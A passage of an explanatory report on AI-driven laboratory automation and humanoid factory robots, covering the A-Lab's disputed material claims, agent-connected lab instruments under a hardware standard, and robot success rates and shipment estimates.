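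A machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published recipes then proposed up to five recipes for each target, based on known compounds similar to the target. A second model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them in furnaces, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. If the software estimated that the target made up half of the product or less, a search program could choose different ingredients for the next attempt. The program recorded which pairs of compounds reacted with each other, so that it could avoid recipes that would fail in the same way.

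By the corrected count the A-Lab made 36 compounds, but closing the loop in this way accounted for only six of them, which the search program found. The other 30 came from recipes based on the literature. The program also had a narrow range of remedies. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. A chemist would normally try regrinding the powder and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the program could not order that treatment. When the researchers reground and reheated some of the failed samples themselves, two more targets formed.

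### What the X-rays could not settle

X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a series of peaks at particular angles. Chemists compare these peaks with the ones they would expect from a proposed structure. In a powder, the tiny crystals point in every direction, which removes much of the information, and different structures can give the same pattern. A good match therefore shows only that a structure is possible, and a chemist still has to rule out the alternatives, including mixtures of familiar compounds.

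Chemists at Princeton and University College London went back over the A-Lab's patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They examined 43 claimed compounds, the original 41 and the two that had needed human help. Among the 36 that the A-Lab's researchers had classed as full successes, they found one or more of four problems in 35:

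- In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8, the researchers had tested the pattern against a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 24, the predicted compound differed from a known one only in having its atoms in a regular order, and there was no evidence of that order.
- In 3, the compound was correct but other chemists had already reported it.

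The most instructive problem is the one with atomic order. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, contains three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The calculation predicted a crystal in which each metal has its own fixed positions. But magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also blend in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random over the same positions. Chemists have studied these blends for many years. The ordered crystal should give an extra peak at about 21 degrees, which the A-Lab's sample didn't have.

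The spacing of the atoms also fits the blend. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a blend the width changes roughly in proportion to the share of each. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a blend with one nickel atom in every four metal atoms. The robots had evidently combined the right ingredients in the right proportions but made a known material.

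For some other targets, X-rays could not have detected the order even if it had been there. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so the two scatter X-rays almost identically. The predicted compound of lead, tin and antimony therefore has practically the same X-ray pattern as a known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues noted that it belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

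In January 2026, more than two years after the original article, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed the word "novel" from the article's title, and they removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the remaining 40 X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36. The other four were inconclusive because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets.

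The correction largely settles the novelty dispute in the critics' favour. But the A-Lab team does not concede in it that most of the identifications were wrong, and independent reviewers checked the new analysis. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a partly disordered version of the target counts as a success. The corrected article counts it, whereas Leeman and colleagues treat it as a different, known material. The A-Lab is therefore decent evidence that robots can follow a recipe and often get the intended composition, but not good evidence that they discovered dozens of materials in 17 days.

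### Making a sample and knowing what it is

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in those 17 days, about 21 a day. Heating took the most time. Each batch took more than two hours to reach 300°C, then heated further to its final temperature, stayed there for four hours and cooled for a long time. But each of the four furnaces held eight samples, and the robots could run them day and night. The X-ray scan took only eight minutes per sample, or about two days for all 353.

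So making and measuring the samples was fast, but working out what the measurements meant was slow. The robots follow an exact recipe, which they can repeat in parallel. Identifying a sample is open-ended, because the chemist has to consider every known compound the ingredients could have formed and then find a test that distinguishes the likely ones. That may require another instrument. Many methods of measuring composition give only an average over the sample, so if it is a mixture, the chemist may have to make a purer one first, perhaps by baking the ingredients for longer.

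The loop could run without this level of certainty. Its software only checked whether the target made up most of the sample, which is a reasonable basis for choosing the next recipe. But the A-Lab stopped working on a target once the software classified it as formed, so a mistaken success ended the search and went into the results, where only a person who rechecked the pattern would find the error. In Ginkgo's laboratory, by contrast, the faulty plate of sugars produced no glow, which made the fault visible.

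Identification could become faster. Leeman and colleagues called for reliable AI tools to interpret X-ray patterns and for predictions that account for disorder. Both are software problems, which AI may solve much faster than it builds furnaces. Adding other instruments to the automated line would also help, but the laboratory would have to buy and maintain them.

The A-Lab has become faster and now works through experiments at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). People set the direction of research and decide what to test next. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the laboratory alerts a graduate student, who can look through its cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

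### More ideas than anyone can test

Software can produce candidate materials with so little effort that even a hundredfold speed-up in the laboratory would leave a long queue. By 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals. At the A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 1,800 years to attempt them all. At a hundred times that pace, it would need about 18 years, not counting the time to check the results. Most of the candidates are surely not worth making, so a better way of choosing among them could save more time than adding more furnaces.

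Scientists in many fields describe a similar imbalance. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble noted in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

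A backlog can grow even while science speeds up. A researcher who has twice as many ideas as before and tests a fifth more of them makes faster progress, but her list of untested ideas grows. The survey relies on people's own estimates of the time they save, which may be too high. Still, it suggests that testing has not kept up with the supply of ideas, as we would expect from the speed-up formula when AI accelerates only part of the work.

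How scientists use AI suggests the same. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered the accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they had all joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

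AI can also reduce the number of tests needed by proposing candidates that are more likely to work. How much this helps depends on the share that succeed. Suppose a model designs proteins to bind, or stick to, a chosen target, and 11% of them do.

At that rate, a laboratory would have to test 26 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, assuming each design has the same independent chance. A 384-well plate like Ginkgo's has room for three times as many, even with four wells for each design. Some targets are much harder than others, so the number could be far higher. A protein that binds is only a starting point for a medicine. Researchers still have to test whether it does anything useful in the body and whether it is safe, which takes much longer than a one-day plate test.

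## Letting AI agents connect and set up laboratory equipment

An automated laboratory can run only the experiments that someone has prepared it for. Ginkgo's staff had to write the robots' protocols before GPT-5 could choose any mixtures, and the A-Lab's program had no way to order a second grinding. Preparing a laboratory for a new procedure usually takes specialists weeks or months. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a workflow for a mobile robot and ordinary instruments that took its developers more than a year. If AI agents could do this work, projects would spend less time building their apparatus.

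Much of the difficulty comes from instruments that follow different conventions. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives centrifuges as an example. Some controllers take a speed in revolutions per minute and others take the force on the sample, and an engineer needs the rotor's dimensions to convert one into the other. Some devices signal when they have finished a command, while others reply at once and carry on working, so a program that doesn't account for this could send a robot arm to fetch a plate that isn't ready. Engineers often write a separate translator for each pair of devices. Seven devices that all have to work with one another would need 21 translators, whereas a shared interface would need only seven drivers.

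### One driver for every device

In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for agents to operate physical devices. It developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Arco Bast, a scientist there, estimated that the integration work for a complicated experiment takes weeks, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*.

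The central part of the standard is the driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver accepts the same simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Each driver also makes its device visible on the network in a standard format so that agents can find it.

An agent needs to know more about a device than its commands. The weight of a robot arm, for instance, may be found only in a paper manual or a technician's memory. Users therefore add notes to the driver in ordinary language, by typing them or answering an agent's questions. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, which settings an agent can change and which safety limits apply. The driver enforces these limits even if the model makes a bad decision.

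Many physical processes move too fast for a language model to think about every step, so it can also chain commands together in a script. In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude moved a laser slightly, checked through a camera where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it had worked out the effect of each adjustment. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further reasoning.

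*Model Hardware Standard*, noze's summary of the preview and its pilots, points out that laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments, such as SiLA 2. The new standard adds a description that is written for a language model to read and includes the physical limits. It does not yet cover devices that lack a programming interface, though Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add one.

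Anthropic claims that the standard cuts integration time from "weeks, if not months" to "hours or minutes". It found a similar saving in a separate test with a robot dog. The test compared Claude Opus 4.7 on five tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera and detecting a beach ball, with a team of people who had Claude's help. The team took 264 minutes, and Opus 4.7 averaged about 12 over three trials. But connecting one robot is easier than connecting a bench of mismatched instruments, so the laboratory pilots are better evidence.

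### Recovering a laser in seconds

QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used the standard for a difficult maintenance job. Its machines control atoms with lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. Vibration or a change in temperature can knock a laser off that frequency, and it may then settle at the wrong one and still look stable. To recover it, an expert sweeps a coarse control until the laser jumps back, makes finer adjustments, and checks the result against an absolute reference. This takes 5 to 10 minutes, plus the drive to the laboratory if the problem occurs at night.

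QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to automate the job, in which four specialists spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script. The script could handle only the failures they had thought of. According to noze, it worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

QuEra then had Claude work on the problem using a test laser. Separate copies of the model proposed a change, wrote it into the script, ran the script on the laser and read the log. They repeated these steps hundreds of times, partly overnight. The result is an ordinary program that runs without an AI model. It reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and adjusts only the relevant controls.

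For the final test, QuEra disturbed the laser in seven ways, a hundred times each, without giving the program any information about the cause. The program recovered the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. The hardest cases took about 10 to 14 seconds. All five misses had the same cause in the equipment, and the program never reported a wrong frequency as a success.

This is strong evidence that an agent can write reliable control software, but weaker evidence about setup time. The whole pilot, which also included fine-tuning the laser, took weeks, as the earlier script had. During those weeks the laser lost its frequency on its own 43 times, and the program recovered it every time. An expert would have needed 5 to 10 minutes for each recovery, so the program saved roughly four to seven hours of expert work. The effort is easier to justify for a company that expects to have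 many lasers in many machines.

Fine-tuning the laser produced better evidence about setup. It involves adjusting twelve settings that affect one another, which a specialist normally does by eye. After the agent had tuned them, the laser ran unattended for about 19 hours without losing its lock, whereas it had previously lost it 1.6 times an hour. QuEra then asked the agent to tune the laser at a second wavelength, which usually takes weeks, and it finished in one night. The first setup was still slow, but the second was fast because the agent could build on what it had learned, including which settings matter most and how far it could safely change them.

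Engineers decided what the agent should work on and reviewed every step, and the laser specialist stopped it more than once from pursuing something that only looked right. noze adds that Claude could not diagnose hardware faults and often paused to ask for approval, which left some experiments idle all night. The baseline is also uncertain. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a critical essay on the pilots, notes that Anthropic's announcement gives several months for the earlier script, not two to three weeks.

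### Dilutions and bubbles

The clearest figure for setup time comes from a Carnegie Mellon University team that connected a liquid-handling robot, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. The equipment ran on three computers with incompatible software, and the plate reader had no programming interface, so its driver had to work through the on-screen controls. Writing the drivers and the coordinating software took about eight hours, whereas a vendor usually needs several weeks. No vendor was timed on the same equipment, but the saving would be large even if a vendor needed only half as long.

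Before running an experiment, the team created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. Six trials are too few to show much about reliability, since a system that misses a third of faults would still catch six in a row about 9% of the time.

The experiment measured a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The team used a dye as a safe substitute for a drug. In the first run, the strongest solutions saturated the reading and the curve fitted badly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the experiment on a new plate, and this time the curve fitted well. Nobody intervened, so this was a short closed loop. The agent therefore had permission to use up materials and change the experiment, which *Who Gave the AI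 Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes from permission to operate the instruments.

According to Anthropic, such experiments now run about three times faster. Most of the gain probably comes from faster handling, because measuring a dye takes little time. A test that needs a day of incubation would speed up far less.

At Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude used the standard to automate a routine measurement of protein concentration. It found suitable pipetting speeds for water and for a thicker protein solution, and it recovered on its own when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip. But the protein solution foamed, and the bubbles caused errors in the liquid sensors. Claude mistook these for a software fault and tried again in the same well with different settings, which created more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move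 to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to a reusable set of instructions.

This kind of mistake matters for setup because a driver's limits would not necessarily catch it. Every command may have been within the machine's safe range, even though the sample got worse. An agent that has learned mostly from software may bring its habit of retrying to materials that don't allow it.

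Some of the automation also relied on people. Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner, reported that its system spotted bubbles in a tube and arranged for a centrifuge to remove them. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the company said the system did this by messaging a human operator, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and back.

### From photographs to a working robot

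The pilots mostly connected machines that already had programmed functions, such as dispensing a set volume. A robot arm that uses equipment designed for human hands also needs to learn the movements. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026, revised November 2026) describes an attempt to have an agent do this part of the setup too. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto with partners in Amsterdam, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

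Researchers give the agent a scientific goal, photographs of the room, any known equipment model numbers, and the addresses that software uses to reach each device. The agent builds a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory that it updates to match the real one and uses to test actions before carrying them out. It looks for existing 3D models of each machine and, if it finds none, builds rough ones from manuals and pictures. It adds hinges and sliding parts, places the machines in a virtual room, and corrects their positions by comparing the simulation with pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist. The simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agent can switch from simulation to the real experiment by changing only the address.

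The agent plans movements in the twin that avoid collisions. These usually transfer well to the real robot when it only has to carry something across the bench. Gripping a plate or pushing it into a holder requires accuracy of about a millimetre, which the twin can't provide, so the agent practises on the real robot with the users' approval, using a force sensor to detect when the plate touches an edge.

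The hardest case was the drawer of a chromatography instrument, a machine that separates the chemicals in a sample. The holder inside left less than 0.4 millimetres of space on each side of the plate. People first attached a magnetic fixture so the robot could pull the drawer open, but the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open. The agent then tried other movements in the twin and settled on putting one finger behind the front panel to pull the drawer the rest of the way.

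This cycle of thinking, moving and looking was too slow for a chemical experiment, so once a movement worked, the agent turned it into a fixed Python script with conditions based on sensor readings and steps for recovering from expected problems. The agent started reasoning again only if something happened that the script didn't cover. As at QuEra, the agent did most of its reasoning while writing the code.

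A person can stop the whole workflow at any time, and the robot has speed limits and stops if it detects unexpected force. In a simulated collision with the drawer, this reduced the force after one second from 20.1 to 7 newtons. But the software checks for collisions only when it plans a movement, and only against objects in the twin. A bottle left on the bench would be a hazard until a camera detected it or the arm touched it.

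### A plate of quantum dots

Bai and colleagues tested the full process by making quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. Chemists already knew how to make these dots, which were cadmium sulfide. The agent designed 48 mixtures that varied in acidity and in the proportions of two ingredients, and assigned each to two wells of a 96-well plate. It wrote the instructions for the liquid-handling robot, tested them in a simulator, and locked the file so that the laboratory would reject any later change.

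The robot filled the plate in 236 commands. In 19 more stages, an arm on a rail took the plate to a sealing machine, put it down to grip it from another side, and loaded it into a plate reader. The reader kept it at 60°C for 8 hours and measured the glow every hour.

The glow was strongest at pH 10, the highest value tested, and the brightest well was still getting brighter at the last measurement. A chemist would probably try a higher pH and a longer run next. The agent did not run a second plate, so this run demonstrates setup and execution but not a closed loop, in which the agent would use the results to choose the next experiment.

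Other parts of the work took place only in simulation:

| Task | Where it took place | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Making quantum dots | Real laboratory | Prepared chemicals, a filled source plate, its layout, approval of the plan |
| Loading a plate into the chromatography instrument | Real laboratory | A magnetic fixture for the drawer, some measurements |
| Running a reaction in an existing flow-chemistry system | Real laboratory | The assembled system and its documents, needle depths, advice on filling the tubes |
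| Designing, printing and fitting a vial holder | Real laboratory | The printer, the stirring device that needed the holder, a prepared vial |
| Arranging equipment in a sealed glovebox | Simulation | An existing digital twin of the flow-chemistry system |
| Preparing six vials at two workstations, with a mobile robot carrying them between the two | Simulation | The goal and photographs of the stations |
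| Carrying a sample between floors of a building | Simulation | A plan of the building |

The physical results are impressively varied. In the flow-chemistry system, where liquids react as they pass through a tube, the agent built a model of 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. After calibration on real measurements, the model predicted liquid arrival times to within 1.4 seconds in twelve new tests. But the agent started with a working apparatus and its published documentation. Bai and colleagues describe a system that can start with an empty room, but so far it has done so only on a computer.

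### Does the next experiment take less time?

Scripts save work during setup only if a laboratory can reuse them after something has changed. Xu and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and a robot arm. The agent saved its programs and notes where its next session could read them. Between runs, the researchers changed the target amounts or moved the equipment. For comparison, they also repeated one version of each task with no saved programs or notes at the start.

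While splitting water between two dishes, the agent noticed that about 0.8 grams still arrived after it stopped pouring. It saved a rule to stop that much earlier, and in the next two runs it hit the target in both dishes. Across four repeated tasks, the time the agent and robot spent fell by 22–59% between the first run and the last, mostly because the agent had less programming to do. In four comparison runs, the agent had an empty store. Three of them took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as the runs they repeated, and the fourth had to stop after the robot cracked a mould.

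The saved programs also worked in combination. In a final task, the agent used 13 of its 14 tools to make two samples of a conductive gel. One conducted as well as a gel the researchers had made by hand, and the other conducted better. This is the best evidence that setup work can accumulate. That evidence is still weak, because Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one bench and with one operator. The robot was also slow, taking nearly nine minutes to pour 25 grams of liquid in its fastest run.

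### How cheaper setup affects the pace of research

Shorter setup times make more experiments worth automating. Suppose a specialist needs 120 hours to automate a procedure, and each automated run then saves a technician one hour. The time saved matches the setup time after 120 runs. If setup takes eight hours, as at Carnegie Mellon, eight runs are enough. Laboratories, including small ones without automation engineers, could then automate experiments they expect to repeat only a few times.

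The speedup from automating setup depends on how long the equipment stays in one arrangement. If a project needs four weeks of setup and two weeks of experiments, reducing setup to a day shortens the project from 42 days to 15, a factor of 2.8. If the experiments run for a year, the same saving makes the project only about 7% faster. Agents that set up equipment should therefore help most in exploratory work, where scientists often change the method.

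Faster setup doesn't shorten the experiment itself. The quantum dots needed eight hours at 60°C no matter how quickly the agent prepared the robot. The gel took 3 hours and 39 minutes, including about two hours of fixed waiting times for heating and stirring. If the agent and robot had been 59% faster, the largest improvement in any of the repeated tasks, the gel would still have taken about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

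More automated benches could still let a field run more experiments at once. Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who connected six instruments in under a week, said that designing a protein on a computer can cost about a cent, while testing one costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. Easier setup would reduce the labour, but laboratories would still have to buy the instruments and chemicals.

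The size of the effect is hard to judge without knowing how often agents fail and how much help they need. Xu and colleagues cite a test of an automated chemistry laboratory in which experts considered only 24.9% of 607 protocols from AI agents executable. Bai and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether their system reduces engineering effort. A fair test would compare teams with and without an agent on the same new procedure, counting all the hours people spend on preparation, supervision and repairs. It would also have to continue for months after the first successful run, because equipment that takes a day to connect may save no time if it needs an engineer every night.

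## Humanoid robots in factories

Factories have used robots for decades. Most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a programmed movement, which works well for welding car bodies because every body arrives in the same position. People still do many of the other jobs, such as picking loose parts out of a bin. A humanoid robot, which has two arms and usually two legs, could take over some of these jobs without anyone rebuilding the factory, since it can use shelves and aisles designed for people. If it could also learn a new job in days, a company could start making a new product sooner.

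Factories that add humanoids without rebuilding may gain less, as happened when factory owners first added electric motors. A factory designed for machines from the start might need no humanoids, but robots that fit into existing buildings may well spread first.

### How software controls a general-purpose robot

Developers usually divide the work between a slower model that plans and a faster one that moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a pair from Google DeepMind. The planning model uses camera images of the room, breaks an instruction into steps and tracks progress until the task is done. The other, a vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions into robot movements. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of sorting laundry by colour. The software first determines that white clothes go in one bin and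 other colours in another, then selects a step, such as picking up the red sweater, and then moves the arm.

Control systems for humanoid robots can separate planning from movement because a robot can't pause halfway through a grasp. A planner can take a second to make a decision, but a hand closing on a slippery part needs corrections many times a second. In Helix, which the Californian company Figure introduced in 2025, a large network interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a much smaller one updates the movements 200 times a second. Conventional control software then turns these movements into motor currents.

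The planner also has to recognise when a step is finished, for instance when to stop pouring coffee. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding such moments, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for moving on to the next step, but too slow for catching a slipping part.

Vision-language-action models learn to predict a robot's next movements, much as language models learn to predict the next word. Many of their examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Sacra's *Apptronik Apollo targets repetitive warehousing* reports that Mercedes-Benz staff in Berlin have taught Apollo, a humanoid from the Texan company Apptronik, this way. Developers also use videos of people at work, which are plentiful but don't show how hard a hand is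 gripping or which motor commands would reproduce the movement. In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once and fall over without damage. Simulators reproduce walking well but are less accurate for cloth, cables and parts that rub against each other, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on the real machine.

Robot data are much scarcer than text. People wrote most of the text on the internet for their own reasons, and AI developers could copy it. Hardly anyone records joint movements in daily life, so developers have to pay for the recordings, and an hour of demonstration takes at least an hour of someone's time. Recording a million hours would take 500 full-time operators a year. Demonstrations on one robot also transfer imperfectly to another with different hands or cameras, though this is becoming less of a problem. Parada reports that a small Google DeepMind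 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

### Language models as drivers

Developers can avoid some of this data collection by having a general-purpose language model operate the robot. In mid-2026, Anthropic found that such models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

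Progress since then has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every dedicated robot-control system. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026, and to 43% three months later.

Language models that control robots directly are still far too slow and expensive for a production line that needs a part every thirty seconds. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot from camera images. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5. Playground projects that if progress continues at its recent pace for a year, the best system will complete about 90% of the hardest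 tasks on a prominent benchmark that uses real robots, but each task will still take minutes and cost roughly $12. Language models are therefore more likely to plan the work or write control programs, as Claude did for QuEra's lasers, than to guide every movement.

### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, and announced the results of a trial on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, a job called kitting. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success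 Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept.

The short preparation time is encouraging. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the robot's performance considerably and that it performed almost as well when it moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

The 96% success rate is hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 80%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 would probably put it between 95% and 97%. The result also depends on whether an attempt means one bracket or a whole container. At 96% per bracket, a container of ten would be completely right only about two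 thirds of the time.

Brackets also suit a robot well, because they are rigid and the job hardly varies. WardsAuto quotes the Mercedes-Benz board member Joerg Burzer on the importance of choosing "repetitive and hazardous" tasks. In more general tests in July, the previous model, using a different pair of hands on Apollo, had much lower success rates of 76% for picking things up from a shelf, 68% from a table and 46% from the floor, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The new model's success rates are 30–100% higher than its predecessors' across more than 200 tasks, but a few weeks of training on one job probably explain much of the difference between the bracket results and the July tests.

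### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a broader test and reports more about its design. It gives language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

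OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. Those four tasks should account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have succeeded in about 21 of 50 attempts at the other five tasks. One of these was loading a dishwasher, where all the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.

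The perfect score on the conveyor task is the most relevant result for factories, but it comes from only ten attempts in simulation, where parts never arrive bent or covered in oil.

Results on real robots are similarly mixed. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots, and people labelled every failed grasp and collision. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

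### Forty failures a shift

A success rate of 96% would be excellent in most of these tests, but it can be too low for a production line. At that success rate, a robot that performs 1,000 operations in an eight-hour shift fails about 40 times, or once every twelve minutes, and someone has to fix each failure. The table assumes that each fix takes two minutes.

| Success rate | Failures in 1,000 operations | Repair time per shift | Most robots one person could look after |
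|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 80 minutes | 6 |
| 99% | 10 | 20 minutes | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 minutes | 240 |

The last column is optimistic, because failures sometimes coincide and the person has to walk between robots. Still, six robots per person would save a lot of labour. The result depends heavily on how long a repair takes. If a dropped bracket jams the machinery and each failure takes twelve minutes to fix, repairs at 96% fill the entire shift and the robot saves no labour. Unnoticed failures can be even worse, since a wrong bracket in a container may stop the line when a worker tries to fit it an hour later.

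A robot that works at half a person's speed needs no more repair time per thousand operations than a faster one, but the company has to buy two robots and find room for both to match one worker's output.

### Eleven months at BMW

Long deployments reveal more about reliability than demonstrations do. In one of the best documented, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's humanoids lifted sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. Figure reported in November 2025 that over eleven months the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. They placed over 99% of parts correctly per shift. Each cycle was meant to take 84 seconds, including 37 for loading.

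At three parts per car, 30,000 cycles of 84 seconds take 700 hours. By this rough estimate, the robots spent more than two fifths of their running time outside these cycles, perhaps waiting for the line or recovering from stops. At 99% accuracy, they would also have misplaced about 900 parts.

BMW Group describes its projects with AI-enabled robots as pilots that help it test and develop the technology under real conditions. Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift but did not say how many there were. BMW would need that number to work out how much labour the robots saved. Figure also did not compare the robots' speed with a worker's. Michael Tam, an executive at the Chinese company UBTECH, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its humanoids were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes.

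### How many humanoids are there?

Estimates of the number of humanoids vary by a factor of two or more. Three research firms published worldwide figures for 2025: Omdia (in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026), IDC (reported by CGTN, 2026) and Interact Analysis (in Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly*, 2026). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted only humanoids sold for industrial and professional use.

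Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. The Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES published a figure of more than 22,000 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*), while a Chinese industry group put China's shipments at more than 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Data from the firm Smart Analytics Global imply a total of about 19,000, since they show that the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids, or 44% of the market (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*).

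| Counted by | Period | Humanoids | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | about 7,000 | Industrial and professional sales |
| Omdia | 2025 | about 13,000 | Worldwide shipments |
| IDC | 2025 | about 18,000 | Worldwide shipments |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | over 20,000 | Worldwide production |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | about 19,000 (implied) | Worldwide shipments |
| DIGITIMES | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 | Shipments |
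| Chinese industry group | First half of 2026 | over 40,000 | Shipments from China alone |

The totals differ partly because they count robots at different stages. Unitree, the maker of the G1, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but booked sales of only 5,215, partly because some customers had not yet formally accepted their robots. The gap between robots built and sales booked is only about 10%, too small to explain why one total for early 2026 is nearly double another.

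The definition of a humanoid probably matters more. IDC classed only 1,300 of AgiBot's roughly 5,200 shipments in 2025 as full-size, so a count limited to full-size machines would leave out three quarters of them. Analysts may also disagree about whether to count small consumer models and robots with wheels instead of legs. The Chinese group did not disclose its method, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which extra robots it counted.

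Consumer models will make later totals even harder to interpret, because a count of units combines them with robots meant for factory work. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, began delivering personal robots in October 2026 at prices from about $3,000, and by early November it had built 10,000. UBTECH's full-size humanoids, which are meant for factories, brought in about 820 million yuan from 1,079 units in 2025, including related services, or more than $100,000 per unit.

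### Five million ordinary robots

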